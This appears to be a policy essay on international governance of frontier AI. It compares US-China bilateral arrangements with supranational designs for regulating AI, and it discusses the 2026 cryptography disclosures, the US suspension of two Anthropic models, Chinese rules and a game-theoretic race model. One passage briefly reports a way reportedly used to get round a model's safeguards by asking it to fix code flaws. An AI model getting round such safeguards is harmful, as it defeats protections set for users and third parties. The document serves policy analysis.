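Trump and Xi expect to meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs will probably take up much of their time, because the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). AsiaOne lists the tariff cuts and the truce, but not AI, as business for Miami. The setting suits an agreement between just the two countries fairly well. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that the United States had hollowed out the G20's own agenda and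 was treating the summit as a backdrop for the two presidents.

### What experts want the two to do

Most proposals from either country are modest. In the May newsletter article, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic". She would start with technical exchanges on how to evaluate models, a shared vocabulary, a way to communicate about incidents, and joint or parallel exercises in which officials rehearse their response to an AI emergency. Sheehan's programme for the Carnegie Endowment is similar. Kelly and colleagues also emphasise routine contact, since officials who already talk regularly will find it easier to talk in a crisis.

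The exercises may be the most useful item on Xiao's list. The two governments could hold one without revealing a model or a real vulnerability, and it would quickly show whether anyone answers the phone and has the authority to act.

Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao wants to build on the Lima commitment. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he wants the two countries to agree on red lines and detailed ways of assessing the risks. That would begin to cover the advisory software that the commitment leaves out.

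Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says that exchanges must be mutual and that China would not accept being placed in a compliance system designed by the United States alone. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Her position will be hard to reconcile with Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, because anyone can download an open model. The two governments could easily agree that proliferation is dangerous but disagree about what counts as proliferation.

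The Chinese experts mostly favour bilateral talks as a first step. Sun would extend the nuclear commitment to Britain, France and Russia and bring it into the United Nations, and Cai says that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, comes closest to supporting an agreement between the two alone, because it argues that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead. But it wants them to lead other countries towards an international framework. These are not official views, although the Chinese government's statement after Geneva also favoured the United Nations.

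The Trump administration, which has rejected global governance of AI, is a more natural supporter of an agreement between the two countries with nothing above it. The two governments therefore have different ideas of where the dialogue they have set up should lead. That needn't stop them from exchanging warnings, but it will matter if they try to write rules.

### What two governments can do for each other

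The dialogue and the channel serve the first of the four functions, *sharing information*. It is doubtful that they would have saved the hospitals. EconoTimes reports that Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. In the hypothetical case, the American regulator had only a worrying test result on the day a warning would have been most useful. Nothing had happened yet, so an official could reasonably have decided there was no incident to report.

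A fuller agreement could fix this with a better trigger. It might require a warning whenever a test shows that a model can break into software that hospitals, banks or power grids depend on. It would also have to name the offices in each government that send and receive these warnings. That will be awkward because, as Asia Society found, both governments have a gap between expertise and authority.

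Crisis communication also depends on both governments being willing to talk. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. During Xi's September visit, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's list of outcomes.

The *common rules* the governments have agreed on so far are human control over nuclear weapons and, if Bessent is right, something similar for other military decisions. They have no common rule for testing or releasing a model. Two strong regulators could make one without much new bureaucracy. Each country could write the same 60-day delay into its own law, and its own inspectors and courts would enforce it.

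Neither government has accepted any verification of its promises about AI. A fuller agreement could copy the missile treaties and station each side's inspectors at the other's data centres, if the two found a way to protect the models. It might be easier to start by verifying claims about single events. Xiao worries that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The channel would let the country responsible for the system explain that it had lost control, but a country planning an attack would give the same explanation. If the country also handed over the system's logs, the other would have evidence to check.

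*Deciding with binding force* is the hardest function for two parties because either can block a ruling by voting against it. The United States and Iran got around this problem in 1981, when they set up a tribunal in The Hague to settle claims between them. Each side appointed three members, and those six chose three more from other countries. The tribunal's rulings bind both governments. Two hostile states can therefore accept an outside decision on a limited subject without joining a world organisation. But the neutral members have an authority that neither government has alone, so a supporter of "nothing above the two" who accepted such a panel for AI would be giving up a small part of the position.

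### What they cannot do for others

A bilateral agreement gives the hospital in Brazil no rights. Brazil receives a warning only if the United States or China chooses to send one. The two might settle on a 20-day delay because their own hospitals can make repairs in that time, even if Brazilian hospitals need 60. If they verify each other's compliance, Brazil still has to rely on what they report. They also can't bind a developer in a third country, which has made no commitment to them.

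A defender can fairly reply that third countries benefit anyway. A model too dangerous to release in the United States is usually too dangerous for Brazil as well, so delaying its release protects both countries while the delay lasts. The two governments could also choose to share every alert with everyone, and they would often have good reason to, because an attack on foreign hospitals can spread to their own.

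The history of the Incidents at Sea Agreement only partly supports this reply. Calmer American and Soviet navies made the oceans safer for everyone who sailed there. But when the two governments extended the agreement to civilian shipping in 1973, their promise not to stage mock attacks covered only each other's merchant ships. Other countries that wanted the same assurances from Moscow had to negotiate their own agreements. Britain signed one in 1986, and West Germany, France, Italy and Canada followed within a few years. Each could offer its own navy's good behaviour in return, but most countries have no frontier AI developer whose restraint they could offer.

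## The case for a body above the national regulators

The case for a body above the national regulators has two parts. First, harm from AI crosses borders, but each government answers only to its own people, and roughly four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. Second, the two countries are rivals, and neither will trust the other's account of what its developers are doing.

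### Harm abroad and voters at home

Suppose an American regulator has to decide whether a developer may release a model and, unrealistically, can put a dollar value on every benefit and harm. Americans would gain $10 billion from the release. The expected harm (each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then added up) is $20 billion, of which $4 billion would fall on the United States, $3 billion on China and $13 billion on the rest of the world.

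A regulator that counts only American losses weighs a benefit of 10 against losses of 4 and approves the release. If the United States and China have agreed to count each other's losses, the total rises to 7 and the regulator still approves. Only a regulator that counts every country's losses, which total 20, holds the model back. The regulator that approves the release has not been lax. Better tests would make its figure for American losses more accurate but would still leave out Brazil's losses.

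The example leaves out what foreigners gain, which is unfair to the regulator. If the model would also be worth $15 billion to people abroad, the total gains exceed the harm and the release was right. But if foreign gains count, a national regulator can also make the opposite mistake and withhold something that other countries need.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had suspended access to two of its most powerful models because of a US Commerce Department order issued on national security grounds. Users in Europe and elsewhere lost access, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, a senior European Commission official, responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". Even if the order was justified, the US government does not answer to the Europeans it affected.

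### Who heard about the weak cryptography

Banks, websites and governments protect their data with cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a practical time. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the affected methods.

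The US government learned of the weaknesses first. The companies say they reported them to it promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They are keeping the exact dates of the discoveries secret, so outsiders cannot work out how much earlier the government knew than others did.

On 2 December, three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), separately urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the American standards for these methods.

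At least one private company was also briefed. Matthew Prince, who runs the American internet company Cloudflare, said so publicly, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and confirmed it on 3 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technology officer, who called the discovery new and valid. He would not name the algorithms, and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

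European Union officials seem to have known much less. *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (Зеркало.az, 2026), which summarises a Politico report, describes them assessing the risk and reassuring the public without enough reliable information. Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel expected Europe to receive the most important details late.

A third country could still tell its banks and ministries to switch to post-quantum methods sooner, because the remedy was public. The European Commission said it shared the American concern and wanted its planned Quantum Act adopted quickly, but it kept 2030 as its target for critical infrastructure, as Gaveas (2026) reports in *Κομισιόν*. German authorities were considering shorter deadlines, according to Claessens (2026) in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*.

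Without the details, though, a government could not work out which systems to repair first or check for itself that there was no immediate threat. A hospital network with fifty vulnerable systems and only enough engineers to convert five this year, for example, needs to know which five to convert first.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, could check a different result that same week. Anthropic had published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. ANSSI largely agreed with a group of outside cryptographers that the attack in the papers was only theoretical, since it would take more than 2^1000 quantum operations. An agency can assess such work only if it is allowed to see it.

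The case is limited evidence for a supranational regulator. The weaknesses have caused no known harm so far, and every extra person who learns the details makes a leak more likely. Britain also got its briefing through an existing intelligence partnership, without a world body. Other countries lacked information, and sharing it is the least demanding of the four functions.

But the partnership shares only what Washington chooses to share, and the NSA's interests differ from those of a foreign hospital. The agency collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American networks, so it can benefit from weaknesses that other countries have not repaired. On 6 December, as Soghoian notes, Reuters reported that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography. The agency had also proposed rules for any further work, including one that would routinely give the American government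 a "first look" at the findings. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) describes European officials and researchers who fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies as the final judges of their own security.

### Taking a rival's word

Suppose the American and Chinese governments both promised to stop their developers from using models to look for weaknesses of this kind. Beijing would have to take Washington's word that no American laboratory was secretly continuing, even though American codebreakers would benefit if one were. Washington would have the same problem with Beijing's promise.

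Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect the same trouble if the two countries only promise to declare their AI chips, because each will assume that the other is hiding some. Suspicion can end an agreement even when both sides are keeping it, because a government that thinks its rival is cheating has a reason to cheat too.

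A neutral inspector could ease this suspicion and would give every other country an answer from a party with less at stake. But the two rivals would probably not fully trust the inspector. Even the design by Scher and colleagues gives special weight to checks that the United States and China carry out themselves.

### A halt led by two powers

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, by which they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. That could take decades. Their agreement would work like this:

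1. The United States and China form an Executive Council, which governs the agreement and can later admit other states. A technical body coordinates the limits and the inspections.
2. Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. A developer needs approval and monitoring for any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and is free to carry out smaller ones.
3. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies in the member countries locate existing AI chips, and the coalition tracks new ones as factories produce them. Any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility.
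4. Inspectors with physical access to those facilities check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.
5. Members also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They check on this through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and programmes for whistleblowers.
6. Countries that stay outside lose access to AI chips and to the equipment for making them. If one of them tries to build superintelligence, members can impose sanctions and may escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

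These limits are very strict. The training ceiling would be 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of Belfield's threshold for frontier training and about a quarter of the computing used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. The Horinger data centre, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, is about 5,000 times as large as the biggest group of chips that could go unmonitored.

The ban on research follows from how quickly training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, so a limit on computing alone would soon allow the abilities it was meant to prevent. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

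Someone who wants regulated progress rather than a halt could keep this structure and raise the limits. Scher and colleagues concede a great deal to people who think the governments of the United States and China are enough, because the design puts those two governments in charge. They expect a coalition led by the two to attract nearly all other countries and to suppress any dangerous development in the rest. They prefer a small council because an agreement is easier to change when fewer governments have to consent.

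A council of only the United States and China can't outvote either member, so at the start both countries would have authority over Brazil without being under any higher authority themselves.

Scher and colleagues argue that enforcement must still be global. They think a halt in the United States and China alone would probably last only a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. The coalition therefore has to find chips in third countries, control what those countries import, and pressure any that refuse to cooperate. A national regulator has no authority to do this abroad, however strict it is at home. The two governments could do some of it through influence, which the design largely relies on, but they would then be governing other countries' AI industries as well as their own.

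### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, give the body at the top a narrower job. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and leave companies and individual models to national regulators. It would work in four steps:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for how a country oversees AI.
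2. The organisation examines a country's oversight and certifies the country if it meets the standards.
3. The country's own regulator supervises its developers.
4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. The organisation could require members to do both in order to keep their own certification.

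In Leveson's terms, the proposed supranational regulator is another controller above the national regulators. It sends them standards and receives evidence about how each country applies them. It is modeled partly on international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering.

This design is the easiest to combine with strong national control. If American and Chinese regulation were as good as supporters of the claim assume, both countries should pass certification with few changes. The certificate would mainly benefit people in other countries, who would no longer have to rely on a regulator's opinion of itself. The standards could also cover a regulator's duties to foreigners. In the hypothetical hospital case, a certified American regulator might have had a duty to warn its foreign counterparts on the first day.

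The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer inspecting a car can't see which AI model wrote the software for its brakes. Members would have to depend on declarations from manufacturers and audits of their suppliers, and software delivered over the internet never passes through a port. The ban on chip exports, the part Belfield's design develops, would be simpler to apply.

### Chips in return for oversight

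In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield sets out four institutions: domestic regulation, an International AI Agency, a Secure Chips Agreement, and a joint frontier project led by the United States with its allies. Of these, the agency and the chip agreement would oversee national regulators. The agency would harmonise and monitor national regulation. Under the chip agreement, a country could import advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified its regulation.

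The agency would develop out of national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models. The institutes would carry out the first evaluations and strengthen their existing network, and governments would agree on safeguards at international AI summits. The agency would then monitor whether countries were applying those safeguards, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI to give countries a reason to join.

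The chip agreement would begin with a unique identifier for each advanced chip and a registry of these chips. It would then add a record of each chip's owners over time, backed by random audits. Later, features in the chip itself could help with the checking. The registry would make smuggling harder, but the auditors would likely have a lot of work, since smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of chips into China.

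The plan assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous numbers of chips. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to spread training over many sites.

### Who would decide

The table below compares how the three designs perform the four functions, and adds who would enforce the decisions.

| | Scher and colleagues | Trager and colleagues | Belfield |
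|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Members' agencies work together to find chips | Members learn which countries meet the standards | National safety institutes cooperate in a network |
| Common rules | Training limits and research bans | Minimum standards for national oversight | Safeguards for national regulation |
| Verification | Inspectors at data centres, plus American and Chinese checks | Examination of each country's oversight | Monitoring, data-centre audits and a chip registry |
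| Deciding with binding force | The Executive Council, at first the United States and China | The organisation grants or refuses certification | The agency grants or refuses certification |
| Enforcement | Members, through export controls, sanctions and stronger measures | Members, through limits on imports and exports | Countries that export chips |

None of the designs needs an international police force. In the certification schemes, the top body determines whether a country meets the standard, and members have promised in advance what they will do if it doesn't. Their own customs laws would already require them to act, which partly answers the objection that a world regulator could only ask governments to do so.

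The answer works best against small countries. If the International AI Organization refused to certify the United States, members would have to stop importing goods made with American AI, and five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Few governments could afford to keep that promise. Belfield's penalty has a similar gap. The United States is home to Nvidia, and Huawei has become the main supplier of AI computing power within China, so the two countries that host almost all frontier developers have the least to fear from a ban on chip imports. (They are not immune, since Nvidia's chips come from Taiwanese factories.)

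A refusal might do some good even if it carried no penalty. A hospital in Brazil would learn that independent examiners did not trust the oversight behind a model, and it could decide not to use that model. The refusal wouldn't protect the hospital from criminals who used the model.

### Political will and slow institutions

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the agreement they propose does not exist. In mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt its development, and the American government has since rejected global governance of AI altogether. Scher and colleagues therefore propose proceeding in stages, starting with measures that build confidence and make each side's activities more visible. Belfield also expects slow progress and notes that the international regime for nuclear energy took decades to build.

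The objection that governments lack the political will to create a supranational regulator is probably right as a forecast for the next few years. But the claim that national regulation would be enough also depends on political change, since the United States and China don't yet both regulate frontier AI strongly. Someone who assumes that much change within the two countries can't simply rule out an international regulator. Domestic and international regulation might even go together, because a government frightened enough to restrain its own companies would have a stronger reason to want its rival's companies restrained too. Even if nobody can create a supranational regulator, it may still be necessary, and the world would then be exposed to a danger without it.

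Slowness is a more serious problem. If training efficiency triples every year, a threshold that members take three years to revise ends up 27 times too loose. The MIRI design keeps the council small so that it can act faster, but this shuts most countries out of the decisions. Trager and colleagues leave supervision to national regulators, who can react faster, but the international organisation then has to judge whether each has reacted well.

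That judgement could easily become superficial. At the Moerdijk plant, Dutch regulators checked that the company had the right procedures on paper but missed its false belief about the chemistry. An international examiner would be one step further from the AI model than those regulators were from the reactor, so it might certify a country that had excellent laws but a regulator that had misunderstood what a new model could do. To prevent this, the examiner would have to repeat some of the regulator's tests, which would require access to the models.

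### Inspecting without exposing secrets

Governments and companies want to refuse access more than any other demand. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan.

Inspectors can reduce this risk by collecting less information. To enforce a limit on training, they need to know how many chips a site has and whether the chips are training a model, but they don't need the model's weights. Scher and colleagues want chips with tamper-resistant mechanisms that could provide this information with fewer visits, though they expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. A body that certifies countries might see even fewer secrets, because the national regulator would handle most of them.

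An inspector who sees less, however, can find out less. Counting chips shows whether someone is training a large model, but not whether the model can break into hospital computer systems, and it would not have revealed the weaknesses in cryptography.

A small precedent from the same week suggests how outsiders might examine dangerous findings. According to ANSSI, the cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice papers received them about two weeks before publication. They then published their own analysis, which a foreign agency could compare with the papers. An international body could employ a similar panel to examine findings that have to stay secret, and let it announce only how serious they were and which systems to repair first. The lattice attack had no practical use, so it was easy to keep secret for two weeks. A working attack on banks would be harder to keep secret because anyone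 willing to leak it could sell it for a great deal of money, and the list of urgent repairs would give attackers a clue.

### Countries outside the two

A body above the states could also end up serving mainly the United States and China. The MIRI design openly gives them control of the council, on the grounds that no AI agreement can work without them. Belfield's agency and chip agreement might favour the United States, because the chip agreement would build on existing export controls, which are largely American. His plan for the joint frontier project also leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase. China would have little reason to accept chip inspections from an agency it saw as part of that plan.

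Scher and colleagues address a related fear, that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They accept that it could, and suggest multilateral control, narrow powers and openness as safeguards. They also argue that the present race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a reason to prefer their agreement to an unregulated race, but the question here is whether a world body is needed if the United States and China both have strong regulators, which would also limit what those few people could do.

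Third countries could strengthen their position by working together, without waiting for Washington or Beijing. A group of them could agree to warn one another about dangerous models, pool their experts to test each new release, and set a common waiting period before their hospitals and banks adopted it. Third countries host about 18 percent of the world's AI computing power, which is plenty for testing, although American companies may own much of it.

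Such a group would also have bargaining power. Dutch and Taiwanese companies dominate crucial steps in making advanced chips, and the European Union could set conditions for selling AI in its very large market. If enough countries adopted the import rules that Trager and colleagues propose, an American or Chinese developer might accept the group's standards to keep its customers, even if its own government refused to join.

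The cryptography case suggests a limit to this approach. European governments consulted one another about the American warning, according to Зеркало.az, and a closer partnership could have begun its own search for the weaknesses. But it would have spent months looking for something the US government already knew, possibly without the best American models, and if it had succeeded, more people would have known the secret. A partnership can test a model after its release, but it learns what an unreleased model has found only if the developer or the host government tells it.

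Third countries also have very unequal bargaining power. Scher and colleagues think their council might later admit states with particular leverage over AI development, and the Netherlands fits that description much better than Brazil. Taiwan has more leverage than either, but China would be very unlikely to accept it as a member. Brazil's best hope of influence might be a partnership with the Netherlands, but the Dutch government would have to be willing to risk its chip industry's sales for the sake of other countries' hospitals.

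## Whether rivals would hold back their own developers

Everyone in this debate relies on the American and Chinese governments to control the developers in their own countries. Even designs for a world regulator leave most enforcement to national governments. Both governments therefore need the legal power to stop a dangerous model and the willingness to use it while the other country's developers keep working.

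### What Washington can order

Most of what the American government asks of AI developers is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

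The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The audits have no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on time and still release its next model before the audit began.

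The executive order of June 2026 is also voluntary. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that its section on frontier models does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to fall under the order. A developer may give the government early access to such a model and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it next. The administration has kept the detailed framework confidential. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish it.

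Ten days after Trump signed that order, his government still forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models that European users lost in June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter arrived on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched the models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Officials had already failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model, according to its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

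The government had plenty of power but seems to have acted on little information. Anthropic received only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company found that other developers' public models could do the same. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that the Wall Street Journal traced the letter to concerns Amazon's chief executive had raised with the White House. The government has not published its reasons, so only Anthropic's side of the argument is on record.

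The legal basis for the letter is also uncertain. A separate article in Just Security identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and the department has often used this power to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. An essay in the Harvard Law Review gives reasons to doubt that the law covers a whole AI model. One is that the department's export bureau has said that potential access to something does not amount to releasing it. Anthropic complied and the department lifted the order 18 days later, which left the question unsettled.

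In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models, according to the Commerce Secretary, quoted by the Washington think tank AEI. The week before the department lifted its order, OpenAI had limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the directive "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed" and said it involved even less process. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and public procedures.

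No American agency has a comparable power over training. An export order on an unfinished model could take foreign researchers off the project, which might slow it considerably, but no official is known to have tried this. The nearest case came in December, when the NSA reportedly halted one line of the companies' work, their AI research on cryptography. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report very large training runs and share their safety results, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

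Some states have gone further than the federal government. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The largest must also publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's law is similar but requires reports within 72 hours. These laws improve the feedback officials receive, but they don't create a regulator that approves models before release.

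A bipartisan draft in Congress from June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily suspend some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Other proposals would give the government more power. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development altogether. Under a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block a model if it first showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

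### What Beijing can order

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also supervises the internet. Interim measures that took effect in August 2023 apply to companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. The CAC can suspend a service that breaks the rules, and it publishes lists of the hundreds of services it has registered.

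This power has delayed releases. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, after regulators cleared it.

The assessment is mostly about content. The first technical standard for it, issued in February 2024, lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a separate set of questions that a model should refuse, of which it must refuse at least 95 percent. A model that was very good at breaking into hospital software could pass. A framework that Chinese standards officials published in September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with making weapons, but companies don't have to follow it. Asia Society found that no Chinese body has a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks.

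The interim measures also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so they don't cover a training run or a finished model that only the developer's staff use. But Chinese officials can often direct a company without a specific law. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. An agency that can tell developers which chips to buy could probably also tell them to stop a training run. The chip instruction seems to have been meant to help Chinese chipmakers, so it is evidence of Beijing's power over developers but not of concern for safety.

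Both governments can stop a release and have done so. Neither has a routine procedure for approving frontier training runs, which Belfield thought a strong regulator might eventually need. The claim assumes strong control, so both would have such a procedure, and the remaining doubt is whether they would use it against their own companies.

### A model of the race

The usual reason for this doubt is that a government that slows its own developers might hand victory to its rival. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model. They wrote about teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI, but a team can just as well be a country. The race works like this:

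- Each country has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum called μ (mu).
- Each country chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- A country's score is its capability minus its safety, and the country with the highest score builds the AI first. Safety therefore costs speed.
- The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its level of safety. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
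- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the countries. At an enmity of 0, a country doesn't care who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

μ measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners, so a country can gain a lot by cutting corners when μ is low.

In an example where μ and enmity are both 1, neither the United States nor China knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.9, so each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If the United States dropped to 0.89, its chance of winning would rise by about one percentage point. Turning a loss into a win is worth 0.9, so this would raise its expected payoff by about 0.009. In the half of cases that it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster would rise by one percentage point, which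 would lower its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the United States has an incentive to cut safety, and China has the same incentive.

The cuts continue until both countries reach a safety level of 0.5. At that level, another cut would gain each country 0.005 and lose it 0.005, so neither has a reason to go lower. The winner now has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. Both countries would have been better off if they had stayed at 0.9.

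When nobody knows anyone's capability, each country's safety level is μ divided by the product of the enmity and the number of countries, up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls to 0.2 if there are five countries instead of two. If there are two countries and the enmity is halved, safety rises to 1 and the danger disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when countries know more. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

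| Countries | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest state in every row. To see why knowledge can be dangerous, suppose everyone knows that American capability is 0.9 and Chinese capability is 0.7, with an enmity of 0.5. If the United States chose a safety level of 0.6, China could overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.4. China would then have nearly a 0.4 chance of a success worth 1. It would overtake, because letting the United States win would give it a 0.6 chance of an outcome worth 0.5, for an expected value of only 0.3.

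The United States can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.4. China could then overtake only by cutting its safety below 0.2, and it would do no better that way than by letting the United States win. The leader's safety therefore equals its lead divided by the enmity, here 0.2 divided by 0.5. A leader takes large risks when it knows its rival is close behind, but it can't react to a narrow lead if it doesn't know how close the race is.

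These results partly support each side of the debate. Fewer racers are usually safer, so it helps that frontier AI is concentrated in two countries, and a strong regulator in a third country would be a poor substitute for that country staying out of the race. (However, extra racers reduce the risk when each country knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak countries then skimp on safety, and a weak country rarely wins a crowded race.) Lower enmity is always safer, which supports those who want the two governments to build trust. But an inspection scheme that showed each government exactly how far the other had got could make the race more dangerous.

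The percentages depend on μ, whose real value is unknown, so they are not forecasts. If μ were 2, two countries that knew nothing of each other's capability would choose total safety even at full enmity. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, and a disaster that hurts everyone equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. A cyberattack that used an AI model released by a US developer might hurt Brazil badly and the United States hardly at all, so the United States would have even less reason to be careful.

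### When one country acts first

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, both countries choose at the same time. The model can also cover the slightly different case raised by the claim about national control, in which one country adopts strong rules whatever the other does. Suppose again that μ and enmity are both 1 and that nobody knows anyone's capability, but that the United States now requires total safety by law.

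| | Chance of disaster | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The United States requires total safety, but China doesn't believe it | 44% | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| The United States requires total safety, and China believes it | 12% | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Both require total safety | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If China doesn't believe in the American law, it keeps its own safety at 0.5 and usually wins. The United States gives up half its expected payoff from the race and barely reduces the danger. Opponents of domestic regulation fear this outcome.

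If China does believe in the law, it has less need to hurry. Its best choice is to raise its safety level to about 0.82, and it still wins two races out of three. The chance of disaster falls to 12 percent. Even the United States does better than it would have by racing, although it restrained itself without any promise in return.

That supports the view that national control is enough, because it shows that strong rules can be worthwhile without an agreement. But this holds only if the rival can see the rules and trusts that they apply. The result also assumes that China will never learn how far behind the American developers are. And the last 12 percent of risk remains until China regulates just as strictly.

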